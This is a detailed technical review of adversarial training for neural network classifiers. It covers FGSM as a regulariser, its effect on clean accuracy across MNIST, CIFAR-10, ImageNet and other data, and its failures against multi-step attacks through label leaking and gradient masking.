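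A good λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the y values are, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that one can choose ε without knowing the noise level, because the penalty is multiplied by the error and so grows with it. Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for one-layer models, including logistic regression. With many examples and an ε that shrinks as their number grows, training on FGSM examples behaves like a lasso whose strength adjusts to the noise, with a further bias when positive and negative errors are out of balance.

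Statisticians had linked regularisation to worst-case data before adversarial attacks on deep networks appeared. One example is the square-root lasso, which replaces the lasso's average squared error with its square root. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a theorem by Xu and colleagues that it is equivalent to regression against an adversary who can change each column of the data table (one feature across all the examples) by a limited Euclidean length. In adversarial training, the limit applies to each row (one example). Xu and colleagues also proved in 2009 that making certain support vector machines (linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes) robust to worst-case changes is equivalent to standard regularisation.

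A model that trains on adversarial examples may still need another regulariser. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues analysed which norm of the weights to penalise during adversarial training. They found that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations get larger.

### Gradient penalties in deep networks

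As early as 1991, Drucker and LeCun penalised the Euclidean size of a neural network's input gradient. Their method, double backpropagation, uses backpropagation once to compute the gradient and again to compute how its size depends on the weights. They argued that a network slightly less sensitive to changes in its input should do better on new data.

FGSM training does not have to differentiate ‖∇x J‖₁ with respect to the weights directly. To first order, the difference between the weight gradients of J on the altered and original images equals ε times the weight gradient of ‖∇x J‖₁.

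Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a family of limits on the attack, training on one-step attacks with α = 0.5 is equivalent, to first order in ε, to a gradient penalty with coefficient ε/2. The penalty uses the L1 norm of the gradient when the attack has a max-norm limit, and the Euclidean norm when the limit is Euclidean, as in double backpropagation. They warned that higher-order terms may dominate when ε is not tiny, so they also tested the result.

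The test compared small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 at many strengths of regularisation. Some were trained on one-step adversarial examples, and others with the corresponding gradient penalty. At each strength, the two groups had almost the same accuracy, average gradient size and vulnerability to attack. Training with seven-step PGD gave similar results.

This supports the first-order theory at small ε. But the attacks used to measure vulnerability changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or just over one brightness level. The ε of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST is 50 times larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also observed that the gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images. A low penalty on the training set therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss is flat around new images.

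Results differ in MNIST experiments with a larger ε. In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019), the penalty applies to the gradient of each of the network's outputs instead of the gradient of the loss. A convolutional network trained with this penalty alone, on unchanged images, had an accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 of 22.6% with the weakest penalty setting and about 45% with the strongest. The same network trained on FGSM examples reached 95.7%.

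The comparison is inexact because the penalty differed from the one in the theory and the FGSM training usually lasted longer. Resistance to FGSM is also weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. Even so, the results suggest that at large ε, an FGSM example gives the network information that the slope at the original image does not contain.

Seck and colleagues penalised the outputs because of the fading described above. The input gradient of the loss contains the network's error as a factor, so penalising it has little effect on examples that the network already classifies well. They saw this as a weakness in a defence, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw it as an advantage because the penalty then regularises only where the model still needs it. Fading can help accuracy on ordinary data by preventing underfitting, but it is a risk for defence because a small gradient at the original image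 does not guarantee that the loss stays low a short distance away.

Lyu and colleagues also criticised the L1 norm because it depends on the choice of coordinates and so treats some directions of the gradient differently from others. They considered this unnatural and preferred the Euclidean norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the choice of norm hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, where the two norms of the gradient were almost proportional across their networks.

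### Penalising the boundary

A different theory replaces the smooth loss with a count of mistakes, and the network's parameters with every possible way to divide the inputs into two classes. If an attacker can find the worst change within ε, the adversarial error is the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its boundary. The rearranged mixed objective splits in the same way, into an ordinary loss and an excess.

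*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that this excess equals ε times the adversarial total variation. Total variation measures how much a function changes overall. For a function that is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, all the change happens at the boundary. As ε goes to zero, the adversarial version approaches the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), with more weight where data are dense. When the data have continuous densities, the weight is the combined density of the two classes. Adversarial training therefore favours short boundaries that avoid regions where data are dense.

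Researchers have long used ordinary total variation to remove noise from images, and efficient algorithms for this rely on an equivalent "dual" formula. Bungert and Schmitt derived a dual formula for the adversarial version of total variation and used it to describe that version's generalised derivatives. This is a step towards similar algorithms for adversarial training.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, asked whether the extra term must reduce accuracy. They studied the ordinary risk plus λ times the excess adversarial loss, which is the mixed objective with λ in place of 1 − α. They compared its minimiser with the Bayes optimal classifier, which always gives the most probable label and so makes the fewest possible mistakes.

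They proved that every minimiser is Bayes optimal if the most probable label never changes within a distance of ε. For the logistic loss, the probability of each label must also stay at least a fixed distance from one half. If the most probable label changes within ε, the minimiser may not be Bayes optimal. The penalty therefore need not conflict with accuracy when ε is too small to change what an image shows.

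These theorems assume that training can produce any classifier, that the full data distribution is known, and that the attack is an exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a particular network on 60,000 images with an approximate attack, so the theorems describe an ideal that FGSM training approximates but may not reach.

### A worst-case loss, or a bound on the loss under noise?

Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted adversarial training in two ways. They saw it as minimising the worst-case loss over all changes to the input within ε, and also as minimising an upper bound on the average loss when each pixel receives random noise between −ε and ε.

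The second interpretation connects the method to an older regulariser, training with input noise. Bishop showed in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization* (1995) that adding random noise to the inputs penalises a model's sensitivity to them. The first-order effects of random noise average out, so this penalty comes mainly from the curvature of the loss, whereas the FGSM penalty, ε‖∇x J‖₁, comes from its slope.

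In the three-pixel example, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel raises the average loss only from 0.403 to about 0.415. If each pixel instead moves by exactly 0.25 up or down at random, the average loss is 0.439, and four of the eight possible changes lower the loss. FGSM raises the loss to 0.784. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described adversarial training as a search for the hardest noisy inputs. As a check, they trained maxout networks with each kind of random noise, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of test images perturbed by FGSM.

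Lyu and colleagues also calculated a second-order term for attacks with a Euclidean limit, and this term resembles the curvature penalty from Gaussian noise. They approximated the curvature of the loss by the square of its gradient, which can be inaccurate. In the three-pixel example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 0.222, but the squared first derivative is 0.110.

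For logistic regression, both interpretations are exact for the adversarial term alone. FGSM finds the worst input in the box, and an average over the box cannot exceed the maximum. With α = 0.5, half of the mixed objective is the ordinary loss, so it is not the worst-case loss, but it is still an upper bound on the average loss under uniform noise. Because the logistic loss is convex, noise symmetric around zero cannot raise the average loss above the mean of the losses at the best and worst corners of the box. The loss at the best corner is no greater than the loss on the unchanged input, so the mixed objective is at least as large as that mean.

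Neither interpretation is guaranteed for a deep network, because one step can go the wrong way. A network with one pixel x and two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let its score be

s(x) = 1.2 − 0.4x − 8 · max(0, 0.4 − x)

and let the correct label of x = 0.5 be +1, with ε = 0.25. The score at 0.5 is 1, and the loss is 0.313. Near this point, brightening the pixel lowers the score slightly, so FGSM moves x to 0.75, where the loss is 0.341 and the label is still right. Darkening the pixel to 0.25 would have raised the loss to 0.744 and flipped the label.

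FGSM misses the worst case here, and its loss is not an upper bound on the loss under noise either. Uniform noise of up to 0.25 gives an average loss of about 0.375, compared with 0.341 for FGSM and 0.327 for the mixed objective. The gradient at x = 0.5 does not reflect the steep drop in the score that begins at 0.4. One-step training can even make such errors more common, because a network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that FGSM produces harmless changes.

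## Did the regulariser reduce error on ordinary data?

The regulariser slightly reduced error on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84% by also training it on FGSM examples. Both figures are for the "permutation invariant" version of the task, in which the network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. This rules out convolutional networks, which usually do better on images.

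### The 2014 experiment

The network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its training images, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%, higher than the smaller network's.

They also changed the rule for when to stop training. The original maxout recipe stops once the error on a validation set (images held back from training) has not fallen for 100 epochs. With adversarial training, that error levelled off and was a poor guide, so they chose the number of epochs using the error on adversarial versions of the validation images, which had not levelled off. They then retrained the network for that many epochs on all 60,000 images, including the validation set. Four of five runs with different random seeds had an error of 0.77%, and the fifth had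 0.83%.

| Network, all with dropout | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 240 units per layer, ordinary training | 0.94% | 94 |
| 240 units per layer, adversarial training | 0.84% | 84 |
| 1,600 units per layer, ordinary training | 1.14% | 114 |
| 1,600 units per layer, adversarial training (average of five runs) | 0.782% | 78.2 |

The first improvement, from 94 errors to 84, is ten images. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, the difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √(94 + 84), or 13 images. They probably shared many mistakes, which makes the comparison more precise, because only the images that one network got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. Even so, a gap of ten would reach two standard deviations only if there were no more than 25 such images, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not report that number.

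The wider networks give better evidence. The gap between them is 36 images, which is 2.6 standard deviations if they shared no mistakes and more if they shared some. The five runs differed by only six images, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gap. But the 1.14% is a single figure, reported without the number of runs or when training stopped. The gain over the best ordinary network in the table is 16 images, and those two networks differ in width, stopping rule and training examples.

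The average error of 0.782% was the best published result for this version of MNIST. The previous best was 0.79%, which Srivastava and colleagues reached by training a network without labels and then fine-tuning it with dropout. Goodfellow and colleagues called the two results statistically indistinguishable, which is clearly right because they differ by less than one misclassified image.

### Repeating it in other networks

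The 2014 networks all used dropout. Nøkland left it out, trained only on the altered images, and still reached 0.78% error on MNIST with two layers of 800 rectified linear units, compared with 1.40% for ordinary training. In networks of the same size with logistic units, the error was 1.00% instead of 1.60%.

These gaps are much larger than ten images, but the baselines came from other papers, whose training recipes may have differed in other ways besides the adversarial examples. Nøkland also used the test set for the initial experiments before switching to a validation set, and that early use of the test set could have made the results look slightly better than they should.

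On CIFAR-10, Nøkland also ran the baselines, and the results were mixed. The table gives the test error, averaged over five runs, for two ways of preparing the images. Simple normalisation subtracts the mean of the data and divides by the standard deviation. Whitening also removes the correlations between pixels.

| Network | Preparation | Ordinary | Dropout | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
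| Fully connected | Whitening | 62.72% | 55.45% | 55.87% | 52.79% |
| Fully connected | Simple | 40.57% | 39.51% | 38.87% | 39.00% |
| Convolutional | Whitening | 14.50% | 12.97% | 13.62% | 12.55% |
| Convolutional | Simple | 15.65% | 15.95% | 17.09% | 16.00% |

Adversarial training helped the convolutional network on whitened images and hurt it on images that were only normalised. Both effects were several times larger than the variation between runs. Dropout also stopped helping in the last row, so something about that set-up made extra regularisation unhelpful in general. The value of ε may have contributed, because Nøkland reports a single value of 0.01 for the convolutional network, and that value changes a whitened image differently from a normalised one.

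Lyu and colleagues tried the method on convolutional maxout networks with dropout. On MNIST, training on FGSM examples reduced the error from a published 0.45% to 0.41%, and using the normalised-gradient step reduced it to 0.39%. These reductions amount to four and six fewer misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, they tested only the normalised gradient, which reduced a small network's error from 12.93% to 12.28%.

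Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy depended on which layer they perturbed. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the 2014 mixed objective and α = 0.5. Perturbing the input during training lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 88.7%, but perturbing the hidden layers raised it to 90.9%. Their own method, which reuses gradients from the previous batch, reached 91.2%. In a much smaller network on greyscale images, perturbing the input raised accuracy from 39.5% to 40.5%, while their method reached 43.3%.

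To find the reason, they measured how strongly the small network's internal representation responded to input changes in different directions. FGSM training weakened the response in every direction, including those that carry most of the information about the image. Their method mainly weakened the response in directions that already mattered little. This is a plausible reason for the smaller gain, though they measured it only in the small network, not in the one where FGSM lowered accuracy.

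### A version that needs no labels

FGSM needs the correct label to compute the loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced it with the network's own current prediction. Their method looks for the small change r that alters the predicted probabilities most, and then penalises that alteration. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise:

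D(r) = Σ p(label | x) · log[p(label | x) / p(label | x + r)], summed over the labels

The linear approximation behind FGSM is useless here. D is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and does not single out any direction. Near that point, D is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the worst r lies along the direction in which D curves most. Miyato and colleagues estimate that direction as follows:

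1. Choose a random direction d.
2. Move the input a tiny distance along d (they used 10⁻⁶) and compute the gradient of D there. This gradient is proportional to Hd, and multiplying by H turns d towards the direction of greatest curvature.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε to get r.
4. Add D(r) to the ordinary loss and update the weights, treating both r and the original prediction as fixed.

Step 2 is one round of the power method, a standard way to find the main direction of a matrix. It requires one gradient computation, and further rounds brought no substantial improvement. For the three-pixel classifier, one round is exact because H is a positive number times wwᵀ. Hd therefore points along w = (2, −1, 0.5) or directly away from it, unless the random starting direction d is perpendicular to w. The normalised-gradient attack moves along the same line but always towards the wrong label,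 while the virtual version can go either way, depending on d.

Miyato and colleagues also ran the controlled comparison on MNIST that the earlier work lacked. They used one network with four hidden layers, chose each method's settings on a validation set, and repeated training with different seeds.

| Regulariser | Test error on MNIST | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11% | 0.06 |
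| Random perturbation | 0.84% | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, max norm (FGSM) | 0.79% | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 0.71% | 0.03 |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.64% | 0.05 |

This confirms that FGSM training reduces the error on MNIST, but it also makes the gradient look less important. The random method applies the same penalty as the virtual one but skips step 2. It removed 27 mistakes, compared with 32 for FGSM training. Most of the benefit in this network was therefore available without searching for a harmful direction. Training on noise had done almost nothing against FGSM attacks in 2014, so a method can reduce error on ordinary data without giving much protection against attacks.

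On CIFAR-10, the gradient contributed more. The error was 6.67% with dropout alone, 6.30% with random perturbations added and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones.

The penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images, which is where it helped most. With only 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the random method had an error of 6.81% and the virtual method 1.36%. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%.

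### Text classification

The 2016 work on word embeddings shows the clearest gain on ordinary data. Miyato and colleagues classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. Their baseline, which already used dropout and pretraining on the unlabelled text, had an error of 7.39%. Virtual adversarial training, again with one gradient per perturbation, reduced this to 5.91%, or about 370 fewer mistakes on the test set. That difference is more than six times what chance would typically produce.

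They also replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones of a similar size, and every adversarial method did better than every random one. They explain this by saying that the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. But the same reasoning applies to MNIST, where noise worked nearly as well as FGSM, so it can't be the full explanation.

The regulariser also delayed overfitting, but with only labelled reviews the model eventually overfitted even to the task of resisting perturbations. The virtual version, which also used the unlabelled reviews, kept its low loss on the test set.

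### A small loss on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large-scale test. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with 50 machines, each processing batches of 32 images, and altered half the images in each batch in one step towards the least likely label. A run of 150,000 steps made about 200 passes over the data. They measured accuracy on 50,000 validation images.

Adversarial training reduced top-1 accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, fell from 94.0% to 93.8%. The top-1 drop amounts to 400 images, about three standard deviations even if the two networks made their mistakes independently, so it is better established than the ten-image gain on MNIST.

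None of the perturbations improved accuracy in a comparison after 90,000 steps. Ordinary training reached 76.8%, and the normalised gradient matched it. Two kinds of random noise gave 76.5% and 76.6%, the least-likely-label method gave 76.3%, and FGSM gave the lowest accuracy, 74.9%.

The loss also depended on how many of the 32 images in a batch they altered:

| Altered images per batch | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
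|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy on unaltered images | 78.2% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 76.3% |

A few altered images did no measurable harm, and a batch made up entirely of them cost almost two percentage points.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training behaves like any other regulariser. On a small dataset such as MNIST, a network fits the training images almost perfectly and loses accuracy mainly through overfitting, so a regulariser helps. On ImageNet, even the best networks of the time made many mistakes on the training images, so a regulariser raises the training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training for models that overfit, or where security matters.

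The explanation is sensible, but one of their own results does not fit it well. When they removed another regulariser, either dropout or label smoothing (which softens the target labels), accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. If the network had simply had too much regularisation, removing some should have raised accuracy. They also trained a deeper model, which lost 0.6 points instead of 0.8, but that difference is too small to show that capacity was the problem.

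The CIFAR-10 result of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues does not fit it well either. Their network trained on 50,000 images without dropout or data augmentation, so one would expect it to overfit, yet perturbing the input made it slightly worse.

### AdvProp and separate statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They argued that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so the single average and spread that batch normalisation uses for a mixed batch suit neither kind of image.

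Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack them, running the network with the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
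4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The auxiliary layers are discarded at test time. Keeping separate statistics removes the need for the mixed batches that Kurakin and colleagues used.

Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that shares one set of statistics. The attack took five gradient steps and changed each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels. These are top-1 accuracies on clean ImageNet images:

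| Network | Ordinary | Adversarial, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The ResNet rows are strong evidence that too much regularisation was not the only problem on ImageNet. In ResNet-152, with the same attack and mixture of images, changing only the normalisation turned a loss of 2.0 points into a gain of 0.8.

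EfficientNet-B7, however, gained 0.6 points even with shared statistics. Xie and colleagues attribute this to its capacity and to an attack weaker than that of Kurakin and colleagues, which allowed changes of up to 16 levels. To support the point about capacity, they tested AdvProp-trained networks on clean images using the auxiliary normalisation layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the small B0 but only 1.9 for the large B7, so the larger network represented the two kinds of image more similarly. Capacity alone is not enough, because ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy with shared statistics.

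AdvProp can improve accuracy with a single-step attack. With one step from a random starting point and pixel changes limited to one brightness level, B7 reached 85.0% accuracy, keeping most of the gain. For B0, the single-step attack was the best one tested. It gave 77.6%, which is above ordinary training. The five-step attack gave 77.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

The five-step version needs about seven pairs of forward and backward passes per clean image, compared with one pair in ordinary training and three in the one-step version. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) modifies the method mainly to reduce this overhead.

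The gains were larger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unmodified but difficult photographs, AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the overall shapes, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. The regulariser may therefore help most when the test data differ from the training data. Later work on sound recordings tested this directly.

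### Recent evidence

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise birds from clear recordings of individual animals. They tested the networks on continuous field recordings from fixed microphones, with background noise and overlapping calls. The input was a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at each pitch changes over time. The attack was a single FGSM step.

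The score measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a given species above those that don't, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. Over seven test sets, adversarial training raised the average from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned prototypes. Both networks improved more on one of the noisiest sets, from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32 respectively. They hardly improved on the set where ordinary training already scored 0.68.

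These results show that a training method that includes one-step perturbations can still improve accuracy on unaltered data. It is unclear how much FGSM contributed, because the method also perturbed the network's weights, as sharpness-aware minimization does, while the ordinary training it was compared with did not. Heinrich and colleagues found larger gains where the test recordings differed more from the training ones, but the correlation for the attack that worked best was only 0.43 across seven test sets, which could easily be chance.

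An effect is hard to measure on MNIST because accuracy is already near the maximum. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares four models, including some trained on PGD examples, and all of them classify more than 99.4% of the clean digits correctly. The paper finds no sign that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, but notes that this may be because the scores are so high.

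### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Much of the later research describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Xie and colleagues cite earlier networks trained to resist attack that lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. In their own experiment, training EfficientNet-B3 only on PGD examples reduced its accuracy on clean images from 81.7% to 78.2%.

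In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable, and proved it for a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical example of that setting. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals 10y/√d plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

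If d = 10,000, each weak feature averages 0.1y. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them averages 1,000y with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign practically always matches the label's. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.1y to −0.1y, which makes the sign of the sum practically always wrong. The same attack can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must therefore rely on the strong feature, which gives an accuracy of about 90%, although using the weak features would give nearly 100% on unaltered data.

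However, the conflict depends on ε. With ε = 0.05, the attacked sum still averages 500y, five standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the accurate classifier is also robust. Its accuracy under attack stays at or above 90% until ε reaches about 0.087. The example is therefore compatible with gains from small perturbations such as those in AdvProp.

The conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy also depends on whether the attack changes the most probable label. At ε = 0.2 it does, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class and are much stronger evidence than the one strong feature. Suggala and colleagues prove that there is no conflict when the most probable label stays the same within ε. Photographs seem closer to that condition, since people still recognise them after a small attack.

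Heinrich and colleagues summarise other critics as holding that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if its output changes only slowly around each example. These critics attribute the losses to training methods or a shortage of data, not to the task itself. Such a classifier could exist even if no known method can find it, so this argument does not refute the measured losses.

Comparisons between ordinary networks provide weaker evidence. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) describes a study by Su and colleagues of 18 ImageNet architectures, in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable. Those networks differed in design, so the pattern doesn't show how making a given network more robust through adversarial training affects its accuracy.

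Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, aims to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness. A regulariser, though, is meant to reduce error on ordinary data. Xie and colleagues chose the strength of the attack by its effect on clean accuracy, and the weakest attack they tried worked best for their smallest network.

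## Did it protect networks against stronger attacks?

One-step adversarial training made networks much more resistant to one-step attacks, but it did not reliably protect them against multi-step attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported results only for examples made with FGSM, a one-step attack, so this weakness went unnoticed until researchers tried stronger attacks.

### Resistance to FGSM in 2014

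On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network, so low confidence was not a reliable sign of an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on examples made for the other:

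| Examples made for | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The adversarially trained network made slightly more mistakes on examples generated for the ordinary network than on examples generated with its own gradient. This is surprising because a network's own gradient should be the best guide to its weaknesses. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which Goodfellow co-authored, cites this result as an early hint that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attackers who cannot see their gradients.

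### Why noise is a weak substitute

Training on random noise barely helped against FGSM. The error rate was still 86.2% after training with random changes of ±0.25 and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Both times, the network's average confidence in its mistakes was above 97%.

For a linear score with 784 equal-sized weights, random changes mostly cancel out, so noise as harmful as FGSM would be 28 or more standard deviations from the average. Training on noise would practically never include such an example, so a network can do well on noisy images and still be sensitive to the FGSM direction.

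Kurakin and colleagues got the same result on ImageNet. At ε = 16 brightness levels, networks trained on two kinds of noise classified 32% to 33% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 36.7% for a network with ordinary training.

### Several steps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained Inception v3 network, which had trained on single steps towards the least likely label, against multi-step attacks. These are its top-1 accuracies at ε = 16:

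| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect of the one-step attack. It barely helped against attacks that took many steps towards the least likely label, and it made networks slightly more vulnerable to attacks that took many steps away from the correct label. Results were similar when the attacks made smaller changes to the input. At ε = 2, accuracy under the least-likely-label attack rose only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

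Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust. They suggested robustness might need a much larger network. Doubling the number of filters in each convolution brought accuracy under one-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but under multi-step attacks none of their networks came close to clean accuracy.

They did find that multi-step examples seldom transferred to other networks, which was one reason for optimism. Among examples that fooled the network they were made for, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples also fooled another network, compared with only 9% to 15% of those made by many steps towards the least likely label. An attacker without access to the network's gradient would therefore do better with one-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist.

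### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM itself, the network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε. The attack had made the images easier to classify. They called the effect label leaking and explained it as follows:

1. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, which leaves a pattern in the image that carries information about that label.
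2. During training, the network sees many such patterns together with the correct labels and learns to recognise them.
3. In the test, FGSM uses the correct label again, and the resulting pattern gives the answer away.

In the three-pixel classifier, for example, the FGSM change is (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25) when the label is +1 and the opposite when it is −1, so anyone who could isolate the change would know the label. A linear classifier cannot exploit this, because FGSM always lowers its score for the correct label, but a deep network can, by responding to the change separately from the rest of the image.

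Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, which supports this explanation. A network trained and tested with steps towards the least likely label was 77.3% accurate on unaltered images and 72.0% to 73.4% accurate on altered ones. Label leaking also disappeared under multi-step attacks, probably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness using FGSM with the correct label, and recommended using the network's own prediction instead. For training, they preferred steps towards the least likely label or a random one. Training on FGSM with the predicted label helped little, giving 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 72.2% for the least-likely-label method.

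They retested the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked labels too. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the version of the image made with the correct label but misclassified a version made without it. The count was highest at ε = 0.3, at 79 of 10,000 test images. Leaking can therefore account for less than one percentage point of the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

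### Gradient masking

Label leaking cannot explain why the ImageNet network failed against multi-step attacks, because its adversarial training examples were made without using the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the failure to gradient masking, in which a network's input gradient no longer indicates which changes to the input would fool it. Attacks that rely on this gradient then fail, although changes within ε can still fool the network.

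Tramèr and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss on one-step adversarial examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within ε raises the loss much, or it can curve the loss surface close to each image, so that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless point. The training objective measures the loss only at the point the attack reaches, so it does not distinguish between these solutions. They compared the second solution to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

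The earlier one-pixel network illustrates the problem. The pixel is x = 0.5, the correct label is +1 and ε is 0.25. This table compares that network, in the second row, with one that has the opposite slope above x = 0.4:

| Score | Loss on the original | Loss after FGSM | Highest loss within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 + 0.4x − 8 · max(0, 0.4 − x) | 0.313 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 1.2 − 0.4x − 8 · max(0, 0.4 − x) | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.744 |

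In the first network, FGSM darkens the pixel to 0.25 and finds the worst case. In the second, it moves the pixel the wrong way, as before. Changing the first network into the second lowers the mixed objective from 0.584 to 0.327, but darkening the pixel to 0.25 still flips the label. Most of the improvement comes from making FGSM move the pixel the wrong way.

### Evidence that training weakened the attack

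Tramèr and colleagues looked for gradient masking in the adversarially trained Inception v3 by comparing the one-step attack with a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss in the ordinary network but only 7% in the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so their directions were almost unrelated in the adversarially trained network.

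The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the trained network's loss was steeper around the images, not flatter. These steeper slopes were less useful to an attacker.

Examples made for other networks gave further evidence. At ε = 16/256, the ordinary network had a top-1 error of 69.6% on one-step examples made with its own gradient and at most 43.8% on those made for other networks. The adversarially trained network's error was 26.6% on examples made with its own gradient, but 35% to 36% on those made for each of four other networks. Measured with each network's own gradient, training seemed to have reduced the error by 43 percentage points. But on examples made for another design, Inception v4, it reduced the error by only 7.5 points, from 43.8% to 36.3%. This undermined the hope that resistance to one-step examples would protect a network whose gradient was hidden.

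Adversarial examples made for the trained network also fooled ordinary networks less often. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made for the ordinary Inception v3, but 31.1% of those made for the trained one. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, as well as teaching the network to resist a fixed kind of example.

Tramèr and colleagues then found a simple way around the masking. They moved each pixel up or down at random by half of ε, computed the gradient at this new point, and then moved each pixel by the other half of ε according to the gradient's sign. This attack still needs only one gradient, but it raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ordinary network's error rose much less, from 69.6% to 80.0%.

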